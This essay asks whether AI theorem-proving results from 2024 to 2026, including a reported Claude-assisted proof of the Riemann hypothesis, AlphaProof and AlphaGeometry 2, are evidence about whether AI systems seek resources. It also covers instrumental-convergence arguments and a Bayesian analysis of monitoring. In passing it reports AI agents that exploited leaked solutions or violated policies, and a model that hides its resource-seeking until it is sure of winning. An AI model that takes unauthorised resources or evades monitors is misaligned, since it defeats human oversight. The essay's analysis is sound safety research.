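# AI mathematics results, 2024–2026, as evidence on whether capable systems seek resources

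## The prediction that an AI asked to prove a theorem would seize resources

In the thought experiment known as the Riemann hypothesis catastrophe, someone asks a very capable AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, and the AI takes over the world's resources to build computers for the task. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities around the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof a day later. Nobody has reported that Claude tried to obtain computing power, money or access beyond what people had assigned to the project.

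The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the Riemann zeta function, a function of complex numbers whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) states the hypothesis as the claim that these zeros lie only at the negative even integers and at numbers with real part 1/2.

Whether the uneventful proof conflicts with the thought experiment depends on what the thought experiment predicts, and for which machines. Resource-seeking means acts by which a system tries to gain computing power, money, access or influence beyond what people gave it for a task. Its allotted budget is the computing power, time and tools people give it, and the amount of text they let it produce. A system can have a very large budget without having sought resources. Writers have used the same thought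 experiment to support at least three different claims about when a machine would go beyond its budget, and a single proof completed without resource-seeking is much more relevant to some of these claims than to others.

### From a remark to a standard example

Most people who tell the story credit it to Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but the evidence for this is thin. Eliezer Yudkowsky described the scenario under its present name in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), a book-length proposal for designing an AI that stays benevolent as it grows more intelligent. In the glossary, he recalled first hearing it from Minsky in slightly different words. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum devoted to such questions, says the idea "possibly originates" with Minsky. By 2022, Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence*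 stated without qualification that Minsky had suggested that an AI designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over all of Earth's resources to build supercomputers. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig make the same attribution in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*.

The attribution to Minsky is plausible. He was close to people who thought about very advanced machines, and he chaired the doctoral committee of the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, as Drexler recalled in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018). But Yudkowsky was relying on something he had heard, and we can't tell from it what assumptions Minsky attached to the remark, which matter a good deal.

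Later retellings also tend to omit that Yudkowsky told the story largely to explain why a competent designer need not fear it. In his version, the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computronium (matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible), killing humanity in the process. He saw two ways this could happen.

In one version of the scenario, proving the theorem is a subgoal of doing what citizens ask, and the AI does not look far enough ahead to notice that its way of proving the theorem defeats that larger goal. Yudkowsky compared this to putting on one's shoes before one's socks. He thought a crude check would catch most such errors if it made the AI spend more effort working out the consequences of any plan that affects a large amount of matter. He also thought that an AI intelligent enough to rebuild the solar system would be intelligent enough to see the problem.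 He wrote that "we won't be blindsided by a Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe", because the builders of a design prone to such mistakes would first see many harmless ones in the laboratory.

The other way is to make the theorem the AI's supergoal, something it pursues for its own sake, perhaps to the exclusion of any other such goal. Yudkowsky regarded this as reckless stupidity. A person who wants a proof wants somebody to be able to read it, and does not want six billion people to die for it. An instruction that conveys only the wish for a proof leaves out the surrounding wishes that made it reasonable. He did allow that an early error might wreck the AI's goals, go unnoticed, and stay hidden because the AI had meanwhile become able to conceal it. Even so, he judged in 2001 that the general tendency of AIs to pursue similar means to different goals posed no fatal problem.

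Nick Bostrom gave the story a more threatening role in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He used it as an example of "infrastructure profusion", which *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, describes as an AI redirecting most resources to infrastructure, at humanity's expense, in pursuit of some goal. The other stock example is an AI that maximises its output of paperclips. In the classification reproduced in EA Forum's *Malignant AI failure mode*, infrastructure profusion is one of three ways a project to build a superintelligence could end in existential catastrophe. The others are perverse instantiation, where the AI satisfies its goal in a way its programmers never intended, and mind crime, where it mistreats computations that have moral standing. Bostrom thought a great many apparently innocent goals would lead to the catastrophe that Yudkowsky, in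 2001, had treated as the result of a blunder common sense would avoid.

Yudkowsky has since changed his account more than Bostrom did. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares describe a fictional AI named Sable, whose developer sets it to work overnight, again on famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Sable escapes its developer's control and gathers money and computing power. It does so because of aims that its makers neither chose nor understand, which arose as by-products of its training, rather than because anyone made proving a theorem its supreme goal.

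### The argument step by step

Behind the classic version of the story is an argument with four premises:

1. The system picks whichever course of action makes a correct proof most probable.
2. Whatever computing the system already has, more would make a correct proof at least slightly more probable.
3. The system is able to get more.
4. Nothing else has any weight in its choice, including harm to other people and the wishes of whoever asked for the proof.
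5. Therefore the system goes on acquiring computing for as long as there is any left to acquire.

The argument is valid, or nearly so, and depends on premise 4 more than it seems to. Let *p*(*c*) be the probability of a correct proof given an amount of computing *c*. By premise 2, *p*(*c*) always rises with *c*, though it can never exceed 1. If the system maximises only *p*(*c*), stopping is never better than using more computing, because even a gain of one part in a trillion is an improvement and the system has no other goal to weigh against it.

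Suppose each further unit of computing carries a penalty λ, so that the system maximises *p*(*c*) − λ*c* and stops where the slope of *p* has fallen to λ. Measure *c* in days of a large data centre's time and let *p*(*c*) = 1 − e^(−*c*), so that returns diminish quickly. With a penalty of one millionth per day, the system stops after about 14 days. With a penalty a million times smaller, it stops after about 28. If returns diminish more slowly, as with *p*(*c*) = *c*/(1 + *c*), the same two penalties allow roughly a thousand days and a million days. So even if more computing would always help a little, the system would turn the solar system into a computer only if it gave exactly zero weight to everything else or if more computing kept helping substantially at enormous scales.

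The penalty has two components. The first is the value the system places on the effort and resources it must spend to acquire more. Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that this component approaches zero as technology matures. Once an agent can build a single self-reproducing space probe, it can gather much of the reachable universe with no further investment, so even marginal benefits justify the expansion. The second component is the weight the system gives to harm done to others. That weight depends on the system's designers or training, and advances in technology do not reduce it.

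A natural objection is that proving a theorem is a task that can be finished, unlike making as many paperclips as possible. Yudkowsky made a related point in 2001 about "once-off" goals, which no later event can undo. He argued that after an AI fulfills such a goal, its continued existence serves no further purpose. Bostrom answers that a finite goal does not stop an agent from acquiring resources, because the agent can always become more certain that it has met the goal. In his example, an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips can make them, count them again, check them against the specification, and then test whether its earlier tests were sound. Each round adds less value than the one before, but the agent will keep testing and gathering resources for the tests as long as no other action has a higher expected value.

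The same point applies to theorems. A proof may contain a slip, the program that checked it may have a bug, and the statement proved may differ subtly from the one intended. The people who certified the 2026 proof ran several independent checking programs for these reasons. They also stopped after a day, as people do when they have other uses for their time. Bostrom's example allows for stopping in such cases, because he specified that acquiring more resources must have no relevant downside for the agent. He therefore showed that the finiteness of a task gives no protection by itself. Protection has to come from the downsides of acquiring more, which brings us back to premise 4.

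### The general thesis, a theorem and two critics

The argument does not depend on the goal being mathematical, and its defenders have taken that as its main lesson. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro began with a chess-playing robot. He argued that, without special precautions, it would resist being switched off, break into other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He reasoned from the idea that a sufficiently advanced system will act like a rational agent with a utility function, a numerical score for how good each outcome is. Matter, energy and computing help to raise almost any such score. He called the resulting tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

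Bostrom thought the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an urge of the kind people resist with willpower. People do not have a drive to file their tax returns, he observed, but filing them serves many of their goals. He restated the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain means, including self-preservation, better technology and resources, would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He also attached qualifications that people seldom repeat when they cite the thesis. An agent that cannot easily acquire resources, or turn them into something useful, may find it a waste to try. An agent with rivals of similar power may find that they have already taken the available resources. An agent whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi may cooperate with people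 as long as that yields more digits, and turn on them when it no longer does.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner, Logan Smith, Rohin Shah and colleagues, gives a mathematical version of the argument. It uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects a reward that depends on the state. The paper defines the power available in a state, roughly, as how well an optimal agent could do from there on average across many possible reward functions. Suppose that one action leads only to shutdown, a final state, and another leads to a junction from which the agent can reach any one of three other final states. If the four final states are ranked at random, the best one lies beyond the junction three times out of four. An optimal agent therefore avoids shutdown under three-quarters of the possible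 rankings, although none of them assigns a special value to survival. The general theorem uses symmetry instead of counting. If the options that follow one action include a copy of the options that follow another, then keeping the larger set open is optimal for at least half of all reward functions, in a precise sense that involves swapping rewards between states. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli (2022) later showed that something similar holds for many non-optimal decision procedures.

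This is a real result, but it does not by itself establish the predicted catastrophe. "Most reward functions" includes an immense number that no developer would ever train a system on. The theorem also describes tendencies across that whole collection, so it does not show what would happen with any single goal, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis. The prediction for that goal still depends on premises 1 to 4.

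In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine the general thesis. He supposed that an agent's basic desires are drawn at random and asked which choices instrumental rationality would then favour. He found biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards preserving one's present desires, and towards choices that leave more options open later. He found no general bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, including resource acquisition, since an agent with random desires is as likely to dislike a world in which it has seized the resources as to like it. Gallow concluded that the biases he found give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that superintelligence would probably bring catastrophe.

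I think that objection is stronger against the general thesis than against the original story, because a theorem-proving system does not have random desires. Computing power plainly helps in the search for a proof, which is all that premise 2 requires.

David Thorstad's objection, by contrast, also applies to the story. In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), he argued that the leading theorems, including Turner and colleagues', face several difficulties. Elsewhere he has stressed the gap between claiming that more power would help an agent achieve its goal and claiming that the agent would pursue power to such a degree that, if it succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. A larger grant would help a graduate student finish a thesis sooner, but this gives us little reason to expect the student to rob a bank. Defenders of the thesis can reply that the student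 has scruples and a fear of prison, while the machine in the story has neither. That is a fair reply, but it makes the conclusion depend on what the machine lacks, which we can't infer for any particular machine from instrumental convergence.

### What a mathematical AI is in 2026

In 2001, Yudkowsky imagined an AI whose programmers specify its goals, but today's theorem-proving systems are developed differently.

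Most of these systems start as language models, programs trained on a vast amount of text to predict how a passage continues. A reasoning model is a language model trained further, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, an automatic check or a human judge scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make whatever led to high scores more likely. Developers choose the tasks and the scoring but don't write a goal into the system, so the dispositions that result have to be investigated.

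Test-time compute is the computing such a model uses while working on a given problem, as distinct from the computing used to train it. A developer can increase it by letting one chain of reasoning run longer or by running many attempts in parallel. Something close to premise 2 of the argument can therefore be measured by plotting how often a model solves problems against the computing it uses. The people running the model normally decide how much it uses.

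In engineering, an agent is a model that runs in a loop, where it can take an action, such as executing code or searching files, and see the result before acting again. It may start copies of itself, called subagents, and give each one a part of the task. A long-horizon model is trained to work this way for hours or days without human input. These arrangements matter to premise 3 because an agent with a network connection and a payment account has many more ways to acquire resources than a model that only returns text.

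Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician or a model can write a proof so that a computer checks every step. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains that a language model can make mistakes, but Lean checks that each deduction follows from the rules of logic and accepted results. Lean confirms that an argument establishes the claim written at the top of the file. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* points out that Lean cannot confirm that this claim is the famous problem, so people have to check that themselves. Lean also doesn't check how the system behaved while it was finding the proof, so a system could engage in any amount of misconduct and still produce a flawless file.

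### Three claims

With this in hand, it is possible to separate the claims for which the story does duty:

(A) Capability alone brings resource-seeking.

(B) An unbounded maximiser with the means to do so would seek resources.

(C) Training for success on long tasks tends to produce resource-seeking.

Claim A is what a casual listener takes away from the popular version, in which a machine good enough to attack the Riemann hypothesis takes over the Earth, with no further condition. Few writers hold it in that form. Omohundro comes closest, since he expected the drives in advanced systems of almost any design, but he made an exception for systems whose builders take precautions. Bostrom's framework conflicts with claim A. Alongside instrumental convergence, he defends the orthogonality thesis, which says that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.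 If so, a machine could be a brilliant mathematician whose final goals include leaving other people's computers alone, and its intelligence would give it no reason to change those goals.

Claim B is the conclusion of the numbered argument. Bostrom holds it for a wide range of goals. In 2001, Yudkowsky accepted it for an AI with the theorem as its sole supergoal, though he thought only a fool would build one. A theorem by Turner and colleagues lends it some indirect support, while Gallow and Thorstad dispute how widely such reasoning applies. Claim B is a conditional, so it can be true even if no unbounded maximisers exist, and one can accept it while doubting that it describes anything people will build. Drexler has argued along these lines. He says early thinkers had only rudimentary AI to look at and had to extrapolate from ideas about human thought, whereas existing systems suggest that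 AI mostly takes the form of services that perform bounded tasks with bounded resources.

Claim C is about the machines developers actually train, and most present disagreement is about this claim. Yudkowsky and Soares hold it as part of a broader view that training gives models aims nobody chose. Ajeya Cotra made the case in detail in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). Over thousands of long and varied tasks, some habits help nearly everywhere, such as getting more time, keeping access to tools, working around obstacles and avoiding interruption. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever preceded success, so it may strengthen these habits as a group, even if nobody wrote down a goal. A model could then carry them into situations its developers never scored.

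Whether training reinforces resource-seeking presumably depends on the tasks. If every training run has a fixed budget and no way around it, attempts to get more resources get no reward, and a model may even learn that they waste effort. But if some environments contain a gap, such as a credential left in a file or a machine that was supposed to be out of reach, an attempt that exploits the gap and returns the right answer scores as well as one that stays within budget, unless someone checks how the answer was reached.

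## When the absence of resource-seeking counts as evidence

A null result is a run in which nobody reported resource-seeking. The system may have had no disposition to acquire more resources than people gave it. It may also have had that disposition but no way to act on it, or it may have acted on it without anyone noticing.

When no one reports that a system sought resources, the weight of that evidence depends on how likely the lack of reports would be if the system were disposed to seek them, compared with if it were not. The lack of reports is strong evidence against the disposition if observers would almost certainly have caught a system disposed to seize computing resources, but it is no evidence if they would have seen nothing either way.

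### Using, asking and taking

People discussing how much computing an AI uses often fail to distinguish three kinds of behaviour. The most common is using an allotted budget, which is not resource-seeking even when the budget is large. For example, a developer might reserve a thousand processors for a week, and a model might use all of them to work on one conjecture.

A system may also ask people for more resources. For example, it might report a promising approach and say that it would need another week to pursue it. This is an attempt to gain resources in a broad sense, but the people who run the system still decide whether to grant the request.

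Taking more resources without permission is different from asking for them. An agent that finds another team's password in a shared folder and uses it to start extra machines has taken resources this way on a small scale. The thought experiment predicts only unauthorized taking, since its AI uses the solar system without asking anyone.

The line between requesting resources and taking them is not always clear. A request is closer to taking if the system exaggerates its progress to get a longer run, because the people it misled have not really agreed to that run. When nobody has set a limit, it can also be unclear what the system is permitted to use. If a developer gives an agent the company's cloud account and tells it only to solve the problem, it is hard to call it theft when the agent starts two hundred machines.

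### Four conditions

How much a null result tells us about taking depends on opportunity, benefit, ability and detection.

Opportunity is whether the system could reach anything beyond its allotted budget. An agent with internet access could, but a model on a machine with no outside connection could not. Some evaluators already account for opportunity. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025), a framework for testing how agents behave with real tools, computed rates of unsafe behaviour only over tasks in which the agent reached the malicious content. This leaves out cases where the agent gives up earlier, such as at a website's login page, which do not show that it is safe.

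Benefit depends on whether more resources would have raised the chance of success, and whether the system had enough information to recognise this. A system that solves a problem with nine-tenths of its budget unused had no reason to look for more, so the fact that it didn't look tells us little. A model that fails for lack of time might have benefited greatly from an extension, but it may have no information about how much time it has left. A request is useful evidence because it shows that the system had identified a benefit. If the system asks for another week, is refused and carries on within its old limit, observers also know that it did not pursue that benefit by other means.

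Ability is whether the system could have completed the acquisition. An agent might find a cloud provider's sign-up page and then fail the identity check. Counting only successes would miss that attempt, and tests in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) suggest it could miss many. Given complicated tasks, Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, attempted violations in 82% of cases and succeeded in 41%. The researchers measured the two rates under different conditions, so the comparison is rough.

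Detection depends on whether observers would have seen the acquisition and reported it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes a case in which o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, searched metadata for a leaked solution to a coding task and failed to solve it that way. The score alone would have shown an ordinary failure. The same paper cites an analysis of web agents in which nearly 40% of successful tasks violated a policy on safe actions. Automated log review also misses problems, so *OpenAgentSafety* measures how often a model acting as judge passed a run in which a rule-based check had found real harm. Even a breach that somebody sees may go unreported, since a developer about to announce a theorem has little reason to publicise it.

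Medical reviewers face the same difficulty when a trial reports no side effects. The guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the trial included, and how long it followed them.

### The calculation

These conditions combine into a single number. Call a system disposed if it takes extra resources whenever it has the opportunity, would benefit and is able to. Let *q* be the probability that observers would catch such a system in a given run. Then

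*q* = P(opportunity) × P(benefit) × P(ability) × P(detection),

where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier conditions hold. A disposed system produces a null result with probability 1 − *q*. A system without the disposition produces one every time, provided that observers never raise a false alarm. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, a null result therefore multiplies the odds of the disposition by 1 − *q*.

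If someone initially gives the disposition a probability of 50%, that probability stays at 50% in a perfectly sealed environment because *q* is 0, no matter how brilliant the resulting proof is.

Now suppose that the environment is partly open, with illustrative values of 0.9 for opportunity, 0.8 for benefit, 0.5 for ability and 0.8 for detection. Their product is 0.288, so a null result multiplies the odds by 0.712, and the probability falls from 50% to 0.712/1.712, or about 42%. Although no single value is below 0.5, the null result lowers the estimate only slightly, because a system disposed to seek resources would still produce one about seven times in ten.

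Reading the logs for failed attempts makes the absence of resource-seeking considerably stronger evidence. If the system would try whether or not it could succeed, and observers would notice a failed attempt as readily as a successful one, ability is no longer a factor in the product. Then *q* doubles to 0.576, and the same run lowers the probability to about 30%.

The even odds are a convenience, and a person who starts at 10% ends at about 7% after the first of these runs. The assumption of no false alarms matters more. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the general factor as (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀), where *q*₁ is the chance that a test raises an alarm about a dangerous system and *q*₀ is the same chance for an acceptable system. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the first run would lower the probability only to 44%. The calculation also assumes that a system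 disposed to seek resources does so at every opportunity. A system that waits for a better moment has a lower *q*₁, possibly close to zero.

Developers could measure *q* instead of guessing it. Kaur recommends a positive control, a reference model known to have the property in question. Here, developers would deliberately train a model to take extra computing power, run it in the same environment under the same monitors, and count how often they caught it. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely construct such reference models but almost never report the resulting rate. Even a measured rate may overstate *q* for the real target, which might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

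### Many runs

Repeated null results are much stronger evidence than a single one if the runs are independent. With *q* at 0.288, each null result multiplies the odds by 0.712, so ten of them bring the probability down to about 3%.

However, runs of the same model in the same laboratory are seldom independent. If ten runs share a sandbox (the closed environment in which an agent works) and a blind spot in the monitoring, whatever hid a breach in one run may hide it in all of them. In the extreme case, all ten runs always give the same result, so they provide only as much evidence as one run and the probability stays near 42%.

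Suppose instead that opportunity and detection are each either present in all ten runs or absent from all ten, while benefit and ability vary from problem to problem. There is then a 28% chance (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) that no number of runs would reveal a system disposed to seek resources. Ten null results lower the probability that the system is so disposed to about 22%, and ten thousand more would leave it there. Lowering it further would require changing the sandbox or the monitoring.

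Deciding what counts as one run also takes care. Kaur counts a hundred probes as one trial when an expert sends them to a model and chooses each based on the last reply. Likewise, an agent that takes ten thousand steps on one problem, with a hundred subagents, has produced something much closer to one null result than to a hundred.

A long clean record counts most against a hypothesis that predicts frequent misbehaviour. In one of Kaur's examples, an evaluator wants to know whether a model's rate of harmful outputs is 1% or 0.5%. A record of 520 independent trials without a harmful output cuts the odds of the higher rate to about a fourteenth of their earlier value. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same record cuts the odds only to 77% of their earlier value.

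The rule of three is simpler to use when nobody has two particular rates in mind. If an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/*n*. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* trials without an event is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* for large *n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A hundred independent runs without resource-seeking are therefore compatible with a rate of 3%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule at a time when some were claiming no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of keyhole operations.

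The rule bounds only the rate of acquisitions that observers detect under the conditions of the trials. If observers would detect only half of all acquisitions, the bound on the true rate doubles from 3/*n* to 6/*n*. A thousand runs in a sealed sandbox with no detected acquisitions do not bound the rate outside the sandbox.

Finding no adverse events is weaker evidence of safety when the observations are not independent, as in a study of tooth varnish. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* (Garcia, Gregorich and colleagues, 2017) reports no adverse events related to the varnish after 10,249 treatments of 2,424 young children. Staff reached a parent after 8,548 of the treatments, and three divided by 8,548 gives an upper bound of 0.035% on the rate of adverse events. But a child who tolerates the varnish once will probably tolerate it again. If all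 treatments of the same child turn out alike, the bound rises to 0.148%, about four times as high. The trials also counted only events that led to a medical visit, which excluded a small rash that one parent reported.

AI evaluators have made the same correction. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models two versions each of 40 workplace scenarios in which an agent could reach a performance target by breaking a rule, for instance by falsifying patient records. Claude Opus 4.7 committed no violations in 80 runs. Because the two versions of a scenario share most of their content, the researchers counted 40 trials instead of 80 and put the upper bound on its violation rate at 8.81%, using a somewhat stricter interval than the rule of three. This null result is still fairly informative, because the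 other 11 models broke the rules in 16% to 63% of their runs, which shows that the scenarios gave models a real opportunity to do so and that the judges could recognise violations. But few of those violations resembled seizing computing power, so the result is only indirect evidence about resource-seeking.

### Whether the prediction can be tested

A critic may complain that the four conditions let a believer excuse every null result. The believer can say that the system was sealed in and had no opportunity, that more computing would not have helped it, that it was too weak to get any, or that it was too clever to be caught. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), by the three founders of the AI company Mechanize, makes a similar charge against Yudkowsky and Soares, saying that their book lacks the evidence its title would lead a reader to expect. A prediction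 about what machines will do ought to be tested against empirical evidence at some point, though a commenter on a copy of the essay objected to its insistence on such evidence.

The complaint is fair against anyone who chooses the values after seeing the result. The remedy is to set them before the run starts, by writing down what the system can reach, whether more computing would help it, what would count as taking resources, who will read the logs and how likely they are to notice. Kaur proposes this kind of advance registration for safety tests in general. Once the value of *q* is agreed, believers and sceptics both have to accept what it implies. If they start from even odds, a clean run lowers the probability of resource-seeking to about 9% when *q* is 0.9, but only to about 49% when *q* is 0.05.

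It is still legitimate to ask afterwards whether the sandbox was sealed, provided somebody checks. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer uses a case from paleogeology to argue that scientists rightly appeal to missing evidence even when they hardly expected to find any. He thinks the appeal is justified because it lets them investigate the auxiliary hypotheses connected with the main one. The four conditions are such auxiliary hypotheses. If a believer suggests that the logs were incomplete, people can check that claim. It becomes an excuse if nobody checks it, or if the believer offers a new claim each time one fails.

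One version of the prediction says that a capable system would behave perfectly until it was sure of winning. In that case *q* is near zero in every run that people could safely carry out, so no null result counts against this version. Small, clumsy breaches don't support it either, because it implies that there should be none. Null results count more against other versions, such as Yudkowsky's 2001 view that harmless laboratory mistakes would come first. Claim C, about the effects of training on long tasks, likewise suggests that resource-seeking should appear in some systems too clumsy to hide it.

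Developers set up the mathematics runs of 2024 to 2026 to solve problems, not to test for resource-seeking, so the values have to be estimated afterwards from what the developers disclosed about tools, budgets and monitoring. The nearest substitute for fixing the values in advance is to estimate them from the set-up alone, ignoring the outcome.

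## AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 at the 2024 olympiad

In the earliest of these runs, in the summer of 2024, Google DeepMind tried two systems on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. AlphaProof searches for proofs in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2 solves problems in plane geometry. Together they scored as many points as a strong silver medallist.

The olympiad began in 1959 and is the most prestigious mathematics competition for school pupils. Contestants get six problems in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and write full proofs in two sessions of 4.5 hours each. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), a gold medal required 29 points that year, and 58 of the 609 contestants reached that score.

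The two systems solved four problems, earned full marks on each and finished with 28 points, one short of gold. They solved neither of the combinatorics problems. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the problem selection committee, marked the solutions under the olympiad's rules.

AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including Problem 6, which only five contestants solved. Problem 6, as given in *IMO 2024 Solution Notes* (Chen, 2024), concerns functions *f* from the rational numbers to the rational numbers such that, for every *x* and *y*, either *f*(*x* + *f*(*y*)) = *f*(*x*) + *y* or *f*(*f*(*x*) + *y*) = *x* + *f*(*y*). The task is to find the smallest integer *c* such that, for any function of this kind, *f*(*r*) + *f*(−*r*) takes at most *c* different values. The answer is 2. A full solution has to prove that this sum never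 takes more than two values and give a function for which it takes two.

### How AlphaProof finds a proof

AlphaProof treats proving a theorem as a one-player game. The position is whatever remains to be proved, and a move is a tactic, a Lean command that carries out one step of a proof, such as starting an induction. AlphaProof wins when nothing remains to be proved. DeepMind adapted the learning method from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go.

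A neural network looks at the current position, suggests tactics and estimates how promising the position is. A tree search uses these suggestions to explore many sequences of tactics, concentrating on the most promising. Lean runs each tactic and returns either a new position or an error. Some tactics split a goal into several parts that must all be proved. Induction, for example, splits a goal into a starting case and a step from each number to the next. *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on an account by the team member Julian Schrittwieser, explains that the search scores such a split by its hardest part.

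The network needed far more practice problems than people had ever written in Lean, so the team trained a version of Gemini, Google's general language model, to translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical English into Lean. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) puts the resulting collection at 80 million formal statements. It is so much larger than the original set because it contains many variations of each problem (Boulay, Moulin and Chai, *Alphaproof and the IMO*, course slides). A bad translation could still be useful, because AlphaProof practised disproving statements as well as proving them.

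Whenever the search found a proof that Lean accepted, reinforcement learning made the network more likely to suggest the steps in that proof. The improved network could then solve harder problems, which gave it more proofs to learn from. This training loop ran for weeks before the contest.

The slides by Boulay and colleagues also show a reward of −1 for each step, which favours shorter proofs, but AlphaProof's proofs still contained pointless steps. In *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser, 2024), a discussion on the Lean community's chat server, the mathematician Floris van Doorn noticed that the solution to Problem 2 opens with an induction on the number 12 and that the whole proof then takes place in the base case.

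For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also kept learning while it worked. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) call this test-time reinforcement learning in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*. The system generates millions of variants of the problem, such as special cases or weaker claims that are easier to prove, and trains on them. Proofs of the easier variants improve the network until it can solve harder ones and, if all goes well, the original problem.

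A system that learns between attempts makes better use of large amounts of computing, because it can use the second day to build on the first. Rute (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for solving a single theorem*, pointed out that running many independent searches is wasteful because nothing learned in one carries over to the next.

### How AlphaGeometry 2 works

AlphaGeometry 2 combines a language model with a symbolic engine, a conventional program that applies fixed rules of geometry to the given facts until it can derive nothing new (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025, *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*). The engine cannot solve many olympiad problems on its own because the proof needs an extra point or line that the problem does not mention. The language model, trained on about 300 million computer-generated theorems, suggests these additions,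 and the engine tries again after each suggestion.

The 2024 geometry problem concerned a triangle *ABC* and its incentre *I*. The model added a point *E* on the line *BI*, with angle *AEB* a right angle. This created several pairs of similar triangles, which the engine could use to complete the proof.

Several searches run in parallel. Some go deep but keep few candidates at each level, and others are wide but shallow. When an attempt fails, the system saves any facts it proved about the original figure in a shared database, where the other searches can use them. When any attempt succeeds, all the searches stop.

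Chervonyi and colleagues tested the system on 50 problems made from the 45 geometry problems set at olympiads between 2000 and 2024. The engine alone solved 16. With a language model and a single search tree, the system solved 38, and with several trees and models it solved 42. The average gold medallist would have solved 40.9.

More computation did not always help. On the 26 problems that needed extra points, a language model that made only its most likely suggestion, with no tree search, solved 2. Sampling 32 varied suggestions raised this to 9. But for a single search tree, results stopped improving at 32 samples and 128 candidates kept at each level. The gain from 38 to 42 problems solved came from combining different searches and models.

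The team also got more out of its hardware by improving the deduction engine's code. On a 64-core machine, the old engine took an average of 1,180 seconds per problem to finish its deductions on a set of 25 hard problems. The new one took 3.4 seconds, making it more than 300 times faster.

The premise behind the Riemann hypothesis catastrophe, that more computing always makes a proof at least slightly more probable, is only roughly true of AlphaGeometry 2. The system left two olympiad problems unsolved, partly because its engine lacks techniques such as inversion, which can turn circles into lines. Chervonyi and colleagues think a solution without these techniques is possible in theory, but would need longer proofs, more extra points and more computing time. Teaching the engine about inversion might well take fewer resources.

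### What people supplied

AlphaGeometry 2 solved its problem within 19 seconds of receiving it in formal language. Google DeepMind reported that the systems solved one problem within minutes, presumably this one, and took up to three days to solve the others. Three days is eight times as long as contestants get for all six problems. Under the contest's time limit, at least one of the four solutions would have come too late, lowering the score by at least seven points.

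Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, asked in the chat-server discussion whether anyone can claim a silver medal after spending three days on a problem. He added that the students would have solved far more if they had had three days too.

Running time also understates the difference, because a search can use many processors at once. DeepMind did not say in its announcement how many AlphaProof had used. Chervonyi and colleagues say that AlphaGeometry 2's language models ran on TPUv4 chips, Google's processors for neural networks, and that the number of chips depended on the size of the model. We can't work out the total computing from this, but it was clearly far too large to compare with a contestant's nine hours.

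So large amounts of computing did help with hard proofs, as the thought experiment assumes, and people provided that computing. DeepMind thanks five of them by name in its announcement for "compute provision and management".

When AlphaGeometry 2 works on several problems at once, they share a pool of machines running the symbolic engine. Each solved problem frees its share for the rest, so a difficult problem can end up with much more computing power than it started with. This is not resource-seeking, because engineers wrote the rule and the language model has no influence over it. However, someone who saw only a graph of processor use might not be able to tell the difference.

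People also translated the six problems into formal language, although the team had a model that could translate problems for training. A small mistake in a translation can make a problem much easier or turn it into a different problem.

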